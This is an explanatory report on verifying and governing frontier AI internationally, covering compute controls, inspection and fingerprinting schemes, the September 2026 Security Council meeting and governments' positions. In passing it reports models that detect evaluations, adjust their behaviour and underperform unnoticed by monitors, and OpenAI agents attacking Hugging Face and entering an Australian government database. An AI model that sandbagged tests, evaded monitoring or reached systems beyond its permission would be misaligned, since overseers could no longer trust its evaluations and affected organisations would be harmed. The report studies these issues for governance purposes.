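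Developers test a model to find out what it can do, but tests cannot completely rule out a dangerous ability. The results can also go out of date if someone trains the model further or gives it better tools. As models improve, METR, a non-profit that evaluates them, is finding it harder to measure the abilities that matter most to automating AI research (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

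Unlike stealing uranium, which leaves the store short, copying a model leaves the original intact, so no accounting system would show a loss. The largest models fill terabytes, which makes an unauthorised transfer somewhat easier to notice, but only while it is happening.

#### Compute is physical

Advocates of compute controls reply that the proper counterpart to uranium is the chip. IAEA inspectors track an ingredient that every nuclear weapon needs, rather than a government's intentions or its skill at designing warheads. Frontier AI similarly needs chips, which are expensive, countable and mostly made in a few factories. Large numbers of them also use a lot of electricity.

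This answers much of the objection, but chips are a less reliable guide to danger than uranium. Physics determines how much enriched uranium a bomb of a given design needs, whereas better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. Chips emit no radiation for a border guard to detect. They also have many legitimate uses, and the same chip can switch from serving customers to training a model within a day.

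Developers may also not need to keep their chips in one place. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) across several continents over ordinary internet connections. It is unclear whether this method can keep pace with frontier training. The critic Milton Mueller argues that governing AI compute as a general capability would mean controlling all distributed computing, which he considers unrealistic at best. This view is too pessimistic about the largest sites today, but Ansari accepts that frontier training could become hard to detect within a decade if distributed methods keep improving.

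#### Rules can cover inputs and tests

Another reply is that inspectors only need to check whether a developer followed a rule, and rules can be about things inspectors can observe. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that outsiders can audit. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty with such constraints. Above a compute threshold, developers would have to pass audits of their models, information security and management, and a network of national institutes could pause development if the risk was unacceptable.

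A developer can follow the rules and still build something dangerous. Baker and colleagues say that proving a model's training stayed under a limit on operations does not show that the limit addresses the danger. Compulsory tests address the danger more directly. Inspectors could, in principle, prove that a company had tested the same model it released and reported the true score, but not that the model had tried its best. Rost points out that recent models detect evaluations and adjust their behaviour, and that full access to a model's parameters and training logs does not solve the problem. OpenAI's own monitoring mostly missed GPT-6 Astra's lack of effort.

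An agency could therefore correctly certify that a company had kept every rule even though its model was unsafe. The certificate would still reassure other governments that the company had not gained an advantage by cheating. It would be dangerous only if they took it as proof of safety.

### Protecting trade and military secrets

Inspectors with unrestricted access would see a company's models, training data and methods, which are its most valuable property. In a military data centre they might also see plans for weapons. Harack and colleagues regard this conflict between transparency and security as the central political difficulty for some of the agreements they studied.

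METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how verification can conflict with confidentiality even when a company cooperates. Anthropic gave METR extensive access to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made the cuts and whether they affected its findings. Readers who trust METR can accept its conclusions, but a rival government would probably want to see the evidence itself.

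Anthropic plans to go further by hosting evaluators from several organisations. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it promises them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. If one evaluator is friendly to the company and overlooks a problem, another may catch it, but Anthropic still decides whom to invite.

Harack and colleagues propose a technical way to check secret work without revealing it:

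1. Hardware in the company's data centre produces short digital fingerprints of the data and code in use, and sends them to the inspectors. A fingerprint does not reveal the data, but any change to the data would produce a different one.
2. The company later sends the real data, in encrypted form, to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard together.
3. Computers there confirm that the data matches the fingerprints, then check it against the treaty's rules, for example by repeating some calculations or running tests.
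4. Only the result leaves the building. The inspectors never see the company's data, and the company never sees the inspectors' secret tests.

Each side can trust the scheme only as far as it trusts the hardware. Nobody can fully check a finished advanced chip without destroying it, so each side might suspect the other of hiding a spying device inside. Harack and colleagues suggest making the monitoring equipment with older and simpler chip technology, either jointly or in a form that both sides can test. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, likewise looks for ways to do verification research that both countries would trust.

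Delaying inspectors' access to a company's records is a cheaper way to protect its methods, many of which would be out of date after six months. But a developer could finish a banned training run long before anyone read the records. A workable compromise might be to send power readings and fingerprints immediately and keep the detailed data sealed until later, unless something looked wrong.

None of this helps much with verifying AI in weapons. AI in a drone or missile is mobile as well as secret, and Harack and colleagues expect only limited verification even after five years of work. They suggest that governments keep AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment so that inspections reveal less. They also want research on containerised data centres, which inspectors could verify and monitor while armies kept their locations secret. An agreement that exempted all military computing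 would be easier to negotiate, but a government could then move a banned project to a military base.

### Matching rules to the checks they need

| Obligation | What needs checking | Main methods | Ready in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share incidents | Whether companies and states report what they know | Victims' reports and whistleblowers | Yes |
| Run common tests | Whether the tested model is the one in use, and whether it tried | Testers with full access, and digital fingerprints | Partly |
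| Declare large runs | Whether anyone has left out a run | Chip and cloud records, satellite images and inspections | Partly, for the largest sites |
| Cap the size of runs | How much compute each run used, and for what | Replays, sensors and network taps | No |
| Halt development | Whether all large-scale training has stopped | Satellites and inspectors if data centres close, or the tools for a cap if they stay open | Only if data centres close |

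Sharing incident reports needs the least verification. Each report is useful even if some countries hide their own incidents, and the victim of an attack can often report it independently. The main gap is incidents that nobody has noticed.

Common tests could also begin without a new inspectorate, because national institutes already examine some models. Testers need enough access to look for signs that a model is performing below its ability, and a way to confirm that the company has not changed the model since the test.

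A duty to declare large runs is the first of these obligations that would give inspectors substantial work. Existing methods can identify most very large data centres and estimate their capacity, so a government that left one out of its declaration would face a real risk of being caught. These methods are much worse at detecting a second, undeclared run at a busy site. The duty could still take effect before the better tools are ready, because a false declaration would at least give inspectors a specific claim to disprove.

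A cap is harder to verify because inspectors must know what the chips are doing, and it also needs a definition of the activity it limits. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose limiting only the compute that companies use to make AI more capable, so that they could use the rest for safety research. Because companies would have reason to relabel their work, Westover and Sheffield would rather count too much as capability research than too little. A cap on all of a company's compute would be simpler to check, but it would also restrict safety research.

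Whether a breach could be detected depends as much on the size of the cap as on its definition. The methods that Baker and colleagues describe are for projects using thousands of chips for months, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would require declarations for any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as an electric shower, so satellites and power records would not help inspectors find them. They would have to rely on the chip register, informants and intelligence.

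A complete halt can be easier to verify than a cap. If governments closed the large data centres, satellites could confirm that they had gone cold, and inspectors could seal the equipment. David (in Somerville) argues that a treaty to pause training today would probably have to work this way, and that technical verification tools would let the data centres reopen. Until those tools exist, a verifiable halt to training would also cut off the businesses, hospitals and researchers that use AI models running in the same buildings.

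## Consent as a condition: which governments and companies would accept each step

Inspectors can enter a data centre only if the host government allows it, and a limit on training runs needs the consent of the countries where most of the training happens. But a majority of the UN General Assembly can create an office or a panel, testing institutes mostly need the companies' cooperation, and the EU can set terms for anyone selling in its market.

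### Whose consent matters most

Those countries are the United States and China. A few others have influence because they supply the chip industry. Taiwan's TSMC is the dominant maker of advanced AI chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the finest features on those chips, and South Korean firms make most of the specialised memory used with them. An agreement to register chips or withhold them from rule-breakers would depend more on these governments than on most UN members.

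Taiwan would be difficult to include because it is not a UN member, and China would object if it joined a treaty as a state. The IAEA has had the same problem since December 1971, when it stopped recognising Taiwan's government, but it still applies safeguards there under agreements made before then.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is a good guide to what an international body can do while important states withhold their consent. The treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of them, including the United States, China and Russia, have not ratified it or have withdrawn their ratification. Its preparatory commission still runs a network of more than 300 stations that can detect nuclear explosions, but it has no right to inspect a suspected test site until the treaty takes effect. An AI body in the same position could collect data for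 decades without gaining the right to inspect a data centre.

### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

In September 2026 France, as president of the Security Council, called the Council's first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. In that year's General Assembly debate, 128 of 194 speeches mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

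Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, told the ambassadors that the dangers were "real and imminent". *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he called for licensing of frontier AI and rejected the companies' argument that competition traps them in a race. He said the companies had claimed they would slow down if they could, and that they are able to do so.

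Three chief executives also spoke. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives the fullest account of their requests:

- **Sam Altman of OpenAI** wanted common standards for measuring what frontier models can do and how risky they are. He also asked for fast, accurate reporting of incidents, and for secure channels through which governments, technical experts and operators of critical infrastructure could share newly found weaknesses.
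- **Dario Amodei of Anthropic** proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He wanted global standards for testing models and a system for notifying other countries of serious incidents. He also asked for ways for states to assess frontier AI and verify one another's commitments.
- **Clément Delangue of Hugging Face**, whose company OpenAI's agents had attacked in July, suggested that developers should have to share full records of what their agents did. He warned against fear-based stories about AI and wanted wider use of open-source tools, which his company hosts.

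Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting system, so all four speakers wanted better incident reporting. They agreed less on what should come next. Governments could adopt Altman's list without letting anyone inspect a data centre, whereas Amodei's request for verification would eventually require some kind of access.

Altman and Amodei both told the Council that their companies would slow down if safety required it. But ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) notes that both companies had released new models in the week or so since their first calls to "pace the frontier". A company can think a particular model safe and still want common limits on later ones, so the releases do not prove that the two men were insincere. They do suggest that governments should not expect much restraint from companies until binding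 rules also apply to their competitors.

The governments at the meeting disagreed more than the speakers did. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, the French foreign minister urged countries to write rules together within the UN, strengthen oversight and set up a global mechanism for governing AI. Britain's foreign secretary wanted companies to be more open and governments to be better prepared for accidents. Russia's deputy ambassador argued that each state should decide its own controls, and that any dialogue should be between governments and based on consensus, which would give Russia a veto over the results.

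### The American refusal

The United States was the clearest opponent. On 22 September President Trump told the General Assembly that his country "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI. He said the United States was far ahead of China and would stay ahead, and that he would not stifle the industry's growth. The next day Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI* recounts that he took the same position there a year earlier, making clear that the UN would not dictate American policy.

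Better verification might not change this position. Suppose a government scores both sides holding back at 3, a race at 1, and holding back alone while its rival cheats at 0. If refusing to sign means a race, the government should sign when it thinks its rival has more than a one in three chance of keeping its word. Inspectors can raise that chance. But a government that expects to win the race and suffer little harm from it might score the race at 4, and it would then refuse even if inspectors were certain to catch every cheat.

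Trump's speech fits the second case. Greater fear of the technology, or doubt that the American lead will last, would give his government more reason to reconsider than better sensors would. Sensors still matter, because a government that changed its mind would want them immediately.

The refusal is also limited in scope. Kratsios objected to dialogue turning into governance, not to dialogue itself. In September 2025 Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using an AI system to verify compliance, though the United States had blocked a verification protocol for the treaty in 2001. Amodei's proposed ban on AI-assisted biological weapons is similar, so it may be one of the few binding agreements the Trump administration could accept.

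The United States has also dealt with China directly. The Center on International Cooperation lists a "narrow US–China deal on AI incidents" among the developments of the General Assembly's high-level week, alongside coalitions of like-minded states and the UN's own processes. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi had reached a similarly limited agreement that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

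A deal on incidents can give officials on both sides some practice in telling each other uncomfortable things, though it creates no inspectors. In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other of nuclear accidents. Eight months later they signed their first treaty limiting missile defences. Talks on the treaty had begun in 1969, so the accident agreement didn't cause it, but the smaller agreement was ready first. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's plan for a halt to AI progress likewise begins with American and Chinese exchanges of information, so a deal on incidents is closer to that plan's first step than to anything the UN has set up.

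Even if a new US president supported a treaty, the Constitution would require two-thirds of the senators present to approve it, so 34 of the 100 could block it. In 1999 the Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty even though President Clinton had been the first leader to sign it. An American administration that wanted an AI agreement might therefore prefer a less formal one, though its successor could abandon it more easily.

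Governments sometimes reverse their positions, as the Soviet Union did on nuclear safeguards in 1963, partly because it feared West Germany's nuclear industry. American fear of Chinese AI could have a similar effect, though so far people have mostly used it to argue for developing AI faster.

### What China has offered

China takes nearly the opposite position in public. At the September meeting, it called for shared global governance (The News International, *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*, 2026). Its ambassador, Fu Cong, said that countries should give equal weight to development and security. A year earlier, a deputy foreign minister told the Council that the world urgently needed a consensus on governing AI (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting*, 2025).

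Much of China's AI diplomacy is about helping poorer countries use AI. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, addressed a group of countries that China and Zambia set up for this purpose (*Remarks by China’s Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong*, Fu 2026). *China calls for stronger cooperation over AI* (Zhang 2026) reports that a Chinese vice-minister said in a speech the same week that China promotes global AI governance within the UN framework.

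In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. As China described it, the organisation would help countries share AI technology and bring their rules closer together. These tasks are closer to those of the "Frontier AI Collaborative" that Ho and colleagues suggested than to the IAEA's.

China has reasons to support global governance in general terms. It has far less compute than the United States, so limits on the largest training runs would restrain its rival first. Its offer of help also appeals to developing countries, which have most of the votes in the General Assembly. China's support may still be sincere, but it does not commit the country to admitting foreign inspectors to a site like Horinger. The United States could test that support by proposing mutual visits to a few data centres. As long as the United States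 rejects global governance altogether, China can support it without having to say what it would accept.

### Britain's route through the G20

Britain has proposed a way around the deadlock. In September Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the General Assembly that Britain could be an honest broker and draw up global principles and standards for AI. He pointed to Britain's alliance with the United States, its ties to the EU and its cooperation with China, India and Brazil. He planned to seek agreement while Britain chairs the G20 in 2027.

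On 30 November he gave the plan a name, the "Manchester Compact", and four aims. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists them:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
4. AI is a force for good, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

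The third aim is the most important for an agency but also the vaguest. It leaves open whether the experts would be British officials, private auditors or international inspectors, and whether companies would have to admit them or only be encouraged to. Burnham offered other countries help from Britain's AI Security Institute, which would publish details of new international standards before the G20 summit in Miami. The government will give its full list of G20 priorities only after that summit, according to a ministerial answer in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

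The G20 is a sensible place to seek agreement. It includes the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and the EU, and is small enough for leaders to bargain in person. It also created the Financial Stability Board without a treaty. But the G20 works by consensus, and the United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit in November 2025. The other leaders adopted a declaration without it. They could do the same with a text on AI, but the text would lack the support of the country with the most frontier developers.

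Norway and Finland launched an initiative at the General Assembly to secure international control of AI, and more than 20 countries have joined, including Germany, Canada and Ireland, according to *Burnham*, a news report in Norway's Teknisk Ukeblad. Members of such a coalition can adopt common rules for their own markets and public services. If enough did, American companies might accept the rules to keep selling there, even if the US government objected. The Paris Call of November 2026 brought in companies as well as countries, though on weaker terms.

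### What UN officials want

In September, Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a shared understanding of when stronger safeguards would be needed. He went further in Barbados on 23 November, urging governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). He wanted the framework to include every country (Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026)).

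The next day he told the Security Council that under the framework, governments should agree on common baselines for frontier systems, common methods for evaluating and verifying risks, and the safeguards those risks require. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he also wanted to hold companies to account, as governments do in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy. He did not say whether the oversight should come from a new agency, an existing body or a network of national institutes. This makes it easier for governments to agree, but they could also meet his deadline with a non-binding document.

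Guterres's second term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue the deadline. One candidate for the post called in September for AI regulation like that for nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). A Secretary-General can call meetings and propose texts but cannot create an inspectorate. Any of the Security Council's five permanent members can veto a candidate, which discourages candidates from making strong commitments that one of those members opposes.

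Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called for international red lines on AI in a speech to the Human Rights Council. He complained that a handful of men hold almost unlimited power over the technology (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). A week later, he called companies' self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient" in an open letter (quoted in Global Issues, *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’*, 2026).

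The IAEA inspires many of these proposals, but its Director General, Rafael Grossi, is less enthusiastic. In July 2026 he told the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti that he was no great supporter of what some people call AI governance. He thought it almost impossible to keep track of everything happening in Russia, China and the United States, let alone to put it all "in one bag" and pretend to govern it. He preferred a practical approach with some common criteria, and wanted to work with the leading companies, as the IAEA works with Russia's Rosatom, to obtain certain minimum guarantees.

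The agency reported in its headline that Grossi opposed global control of AI, but his quoted words are milder. His objection, like that of the Russian researcher Vadim Kozyulin, applies better to a body that oversees every use of AI than to one that monitors only the largest data centres. His common criteria and minimum guarantees would also be a reasonable start for the narrower body.

Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) are more hopeful, arguing in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Mary Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü led the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons from 2010 to 2018. Their precedents show that rivals can consent to intrusive controls, but rivals may not do so in time for AI, since the talks on chemical weapons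 alone took 12 years.

### The companies' plans and the charge of capture

Companies cannot veto a treaty, but their attitude affects whether governments sign one, as it did in the talks on chemical and biological weapons. In mid-2026 Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each published a plan for regulating frontier AI.

*AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all three men wanted independent outsiders to test frontier models before release. They also wanted a single body to set standards, certify that companies meet them, and restrict access to models it judged too dangerous. Their plans covered only the most powerful models. They disagreed about how much power the US government should hold. Amodei wanted a federal agency with the power to block a release, similar to the Federal Aviation Administration.

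All three plans would put the United States in charge, so a company can support strict regulation at home without consenting to international inspectors. The same executives also call for global cooperation, which makes this distinction easy to miss. Altman told the Security Council that decisions about AI should not be left to "labs in San Francisco alone", according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). A body in Washington would give Americans a say in those decisions without giving one to the other countries at the meeting.

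Critics suspect the companies of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself, often by burdening competitors. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through "fear-mongering". The worry has some basis, because a fixed testing cost weighs more heavily on smaller companies. If the required tests cost $5 million for each model, one round would add about 0.05% to Anthropic's quarterly computing bill of almost $10 billion, but would take up a tenth of a start-up's $50 million budget.

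But the plans would exempt most start-ups, because they cover only the most powerful models. Amodei's agency could also block Anthropic's releases, and Anthropic expects its proposed threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations to affect it more than most of its rivals. These choices suggest that the company isn't interested only in protecting itself. Start-ups may not stay exempt, though, because each cut in a compute threshold would bring smaller developers under rules that the largest ones helped to write.

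Capture can also happen later, when a regulator relies on the companies for its staff, its tests and its understanding of the technology. An international agency would face the same risk, and governments could reduce it by paying for the testing themselves and publishing the results. The companies' warnings may be true whatever their motives. Bengio told the Security Council that many people dismiss the warnings as marketing, but that independent experts have confirmed the behaviour they are based on.

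### What countries without frontier developers want

Most governments host no frontier developer and have little to lose from inspections. They could still refuse to join an agency, or join but underfund it, if it seemed to serve only the leading powers. Their support matters most for steps that need wide participation, such as registering chips, reporting incidents and closing markets to rule-breakers. Developers trying to avoid the agreement could also move to a country outside it.

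Among other things, these states want a say in how AI is governed. Guterres told the Security Council that most states have had little influence over technologies that will shape their futures. In September, for example, an American company's AI agent got into an Australian government system. A country in that position needs to find out what happened, and at present it depends largely on the company to tell it.

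Developing countries want access to AI. At the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give countries a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of chips. They also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, and called for stronger institutions to manage AI risks, particularly in the global South. The resulting Bridgetown Call to Action calls on governments, companies, foundations and financial institutions to invest more in developing countries' ability to use AI, but it is not binding.

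#### The nuclear bargain as a model

The IAEA combines safeguards with practical help. Its technical cooperation programme trains staff and supplies equipment for uses such as cancer treatment, crop breeding and pest control. Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also promises members the fullest possible exchange of technology for peaceful purposes. This help gives a country with no nuclear industry a reason to join an organisation that mostly inspects other countries' reactors.

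Developing countries have long complained that the IAEA's bargain is uneven, because safeguards are funded from the regular budget, which members must pay, while technical cooperation depends mainly on voluntary contributions. The computing pools proposed in Bridgetown would start with the same weakness. If this help is meant to persuade countries to accept inspections, its funding should be as secure as the funding for inspectors.

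The sums could be modest. In the early 2020s the IAEA's technical cooperation fund had a target of about €90 million a year, or roughly $100 million. That would buy some 3,200 H100 chips a year at $31,000 each, if none of it went to buildings or electricity. Those chips would have about 0.3% of the capacity of Colossus 2, too little to make anyone a frontier developer but enough for universities and health ministries to run useful models and adapt them to local languages.

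However, sharing the technology can spread the danger. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. AI chips could cause a similar problem. If algorithms keep improving, 3,200 chips might be enough within two years to match one of today's largest training runs. Sponsors of a regional chip pool should therefore require it to record who uses the chips and for what, and to let inspectors read the records. A few shared sites would be much easier to check than the same chips spread over dozens of countries, and a new agency could practise inspections there without controversy.

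Benefit-sharing is unlikely to win over the United States or China, which would pay for the benefits rather than receive them. But it could leave them more isolated if they refused.

### Who supports each step

The table lists positions that governments, officials and executives have stated. A dash means that the statements described above leave the position open.

| Actor | Sharing incidents | Common standards or tests | Independent checks | International rules | New international agency |
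|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Supports a narrow deal with China | — | — | Opposes global regulation | Opposes global governance |
| China | Supports a narrow deal with the United States | — | — | Supports global governance through the UN | Supports a cooperation organisation |
| Britain | Supports | Supports | Supports | Supports a compact through the G20 | — |
| France | — | — | Supports stronger oversight | Supports, through the UN | Supports a global mechanism of unspecified form |
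| Russia | — | — | — | Prefers national controls | — |
| Norway, Finland and partners | — | — | — | Support international control | — |
| Bridgetown participants | — | — | — | Support an initiative on human control | Support stronger institutions of unspecified form |
| António Guterres, UN | Supports | Supports | Supports | Supports a framework within a year | — |
| Volker Türk, UN | — | — | — | Supports red lines | — |
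| Rafael Grossi, IAEA | — | Supports common criteria | Supports minimum guarantees from companies | Doubtful | — |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Supports | Supports | Supports outside tests before release | — | — (wants a US-led body) |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Supports | Supports | Supports, including verification between states | Supports narrow agreements | — (wants a US agency) |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | — | Supports, under a US-led body | Supports outside tests before release | — | — (wants a US-led body) |
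| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Supports, and would make it compulsory | Supports, for monitoring and disclosing incidents | — | — | — |

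## Whether to act before the danger is proven

A government that has not decided whether it wants an agency can wait for clearer evidence of danger. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI warned against this in paragraph 206 of its report. AI systems are fast, autonomous and opaque, it wrote, so a response that begins only after a threat has emerged may "come too late". Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

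1. Some harms from AI could be severe and irreversible.
2. National and voluntary measures would not prevent them.
3. An international agency could.
4. Building an agency takes longer than the warning would last.

If all four premises are true, governments that want to prevent the harm must start building the agency before anyone has proved the danger. The premises don't settle whether governments should start, because they leave out the cost of building an agency for a danger that never comes.

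### Objections to the premises

Many AI researchers accept the first premise. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. The survey measures opinion, though, and a startling new ability does not by itself amount to a disaster. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that how quickly people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than its capabilities will. For example, AI may discover drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years.

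That argument works better for medicine and jobs than for attacks. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan accept that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt anything. The premise that severe harm could happen therefore still holds, but how much governments should spend on preventing it depends on how likely it is.

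The second premise is mainly about competition. More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed the July 2026 letter asking for tools to slow AI development. The letter, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Companies can still stop briefly. Sam Altman said the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A long pause would do far more harm to a company's competitive position. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

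Kapoor and Narayanan think national measures could achieve much more if they focused on limiting the damage, an approach they call resilience. After the first internet worms caused billions of dollars of damage, companies paid people to report flaws, made browsers and operating systems safer, and fixed problems faster. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Against biological attacks, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. These defences work wherever an attack comes from and do not need a foreign government's consent. Non-proliferation, by contrast, relies on a single chokepoint, and a breakthrough that made training cheap could remove it.

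In their November essay, Kapoor and colleagues argue that resilience is the most neglected defence and should become central. They see existing institutions as a source of stability but say these institutions need serious reform. They accept that slowing AI can gain valuable time, but object to treating it as the main way to keep people safe.

Resilience is the best alternative to an agency, and it is most convincing for hacking, where defenders can use the same tools as attackers and know their own systems better. Biological attacks are harder to defend against. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, points out that they take less time and money than the defences, which need factories and equipment. Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that the US government is bad at the patient, coordinated work that resilience requires. Resilience and an agency are compatible, since an agency that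 collected incident reports would tell defenders what to fix.

The third premise has the least evidence because nobody has tried an international AI agency. Kapoor and Narayanan note that nuclear non-proliferation took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, even though nuclear weapons are hard to build without enriched uranium. They see no equivalent bottleneck in AI, where rivals can match the leading models within months. But Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often make up for verification technology that is not ready.

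The inspectorate would not have to be huge. About 100 international staff enforce the chemical weapons ban, and the IAEA carries out some 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University (2026). An agency that visited only the largest AI data centres would have far fewer sites to inspect, but it could do little about models that people had already downloaded. The premise is more plausible if narrowed to an agency preventing some of the harm that the few largest developers might cause.

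On the fourth premise, the IAEA took eight or nine years to carry out its first inspection. Even a voluntary international standard on managing AI risk took four to five years, which an industry expert quoted in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) called far too long. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that even superintelligent AI would not necessarily speed up treaty negotiations much.

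Governments can move faster when they are frightened, as they did after Chernobyl and the 1991 Gulf War, but then they either did without inspectors or used staff who were already trained. The AI incidents of 2026 may have been the warning, in which case the time to act is already running out. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) adds that when failures can spread quickly through connected systems, a response that waits for fuller information may no longer work.

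### Lead time against warning time

Lead time is the time from the decision to build an institution to its first working inspection or decision. Warning time is the time from when governments recognise a danger to when it causes harm. The figures in the following example are illustrative.

Suppose the lead time for building the agency is four years and the warning time before the harm is two. If governments recognise the danger in January 2030 and start building then, the agency will be ready in January 2034, two years after the harm comes in January 2032. To have it ready in time, they would have to start by January 2028, two years before they recognise the danger.

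Now suppose that earlier preparation has cut the remaining lead time to one year. Governments could wait until January 2030 to start building the agency and have it working in January 2031, with a year to spare. They would still have had to act before the danger was clear, but only to pay for the preparation.

#### The cost of a false alarm

Suppose the disaster would cost $1 trillion, and an agency that was ready in time would prevent a fifth of that. The agency would cost $50 billion, including the economic losses from its restrictions. Preparation would cost $500 million. A government that waits without preparing would be too late to prevent any of the harm, and we assume for simplicity that it would spend nothing. The table shows the total cost of each choice in billions of dollars.

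| Choice | No danger | Danger, with at least a year's warning | Danger, with less warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Prepare now, build when warned | 0.5 | 850.5 | 1,000.5 |
| Build now | 50 | 850 | 850 |

Building now costs $50 billion whether or not the danger is real and prevents $200 billion of harm if it is, so building now beats waiting only if the chance of the danger is above 25%. If the warning always lasts at least a year, preparing beats waiting whenever that chance is above about 0.3%, because preparing wastes only $500 million if the danger isn't real.

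The case for building now is stronger if the warning might be short. If half of all such dangers would arrive with less than a year's warning, building now beats preparing once the chance of danger exceeds about 40%. That threshold would fall much further, to about 0.5%, if the loss were $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output. People who fear extinction, such as Scher and colleagues, therefore have reason to want strong controls soon, while people who expect smaller or slower harms can reasonably stop at preparation.

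Preparing an agency in advance also makes it easier for governments to launch one by mistake. If the chance of a real danger is 5% and the warning is always long enough, preparing is worth $7 billion more than waiting, on average. That gain falls to about $2 billion if, when there is no danger, governments have a 10% chance of thinking there is and building the agency anyway. If the triggers for activating the agency leave the chance of such a mistake above roughly 15%, preparing is worse than waiting.

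### Rules that outlast the technology

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma about when to regulate. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes his remark that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is obvious, the technology is so widely used that changing it is slow and expensive.

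Governments have sometimes regulated too early. Kapoor and Narayanan describe how the US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations removed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026), which applies Collingridge's dilemma to AI governance, also finds overreach in early attempts to regulate cyberspace. In AI, Anthropic has disclosed that it trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so a treaty limited to larger runs would not have covered them.

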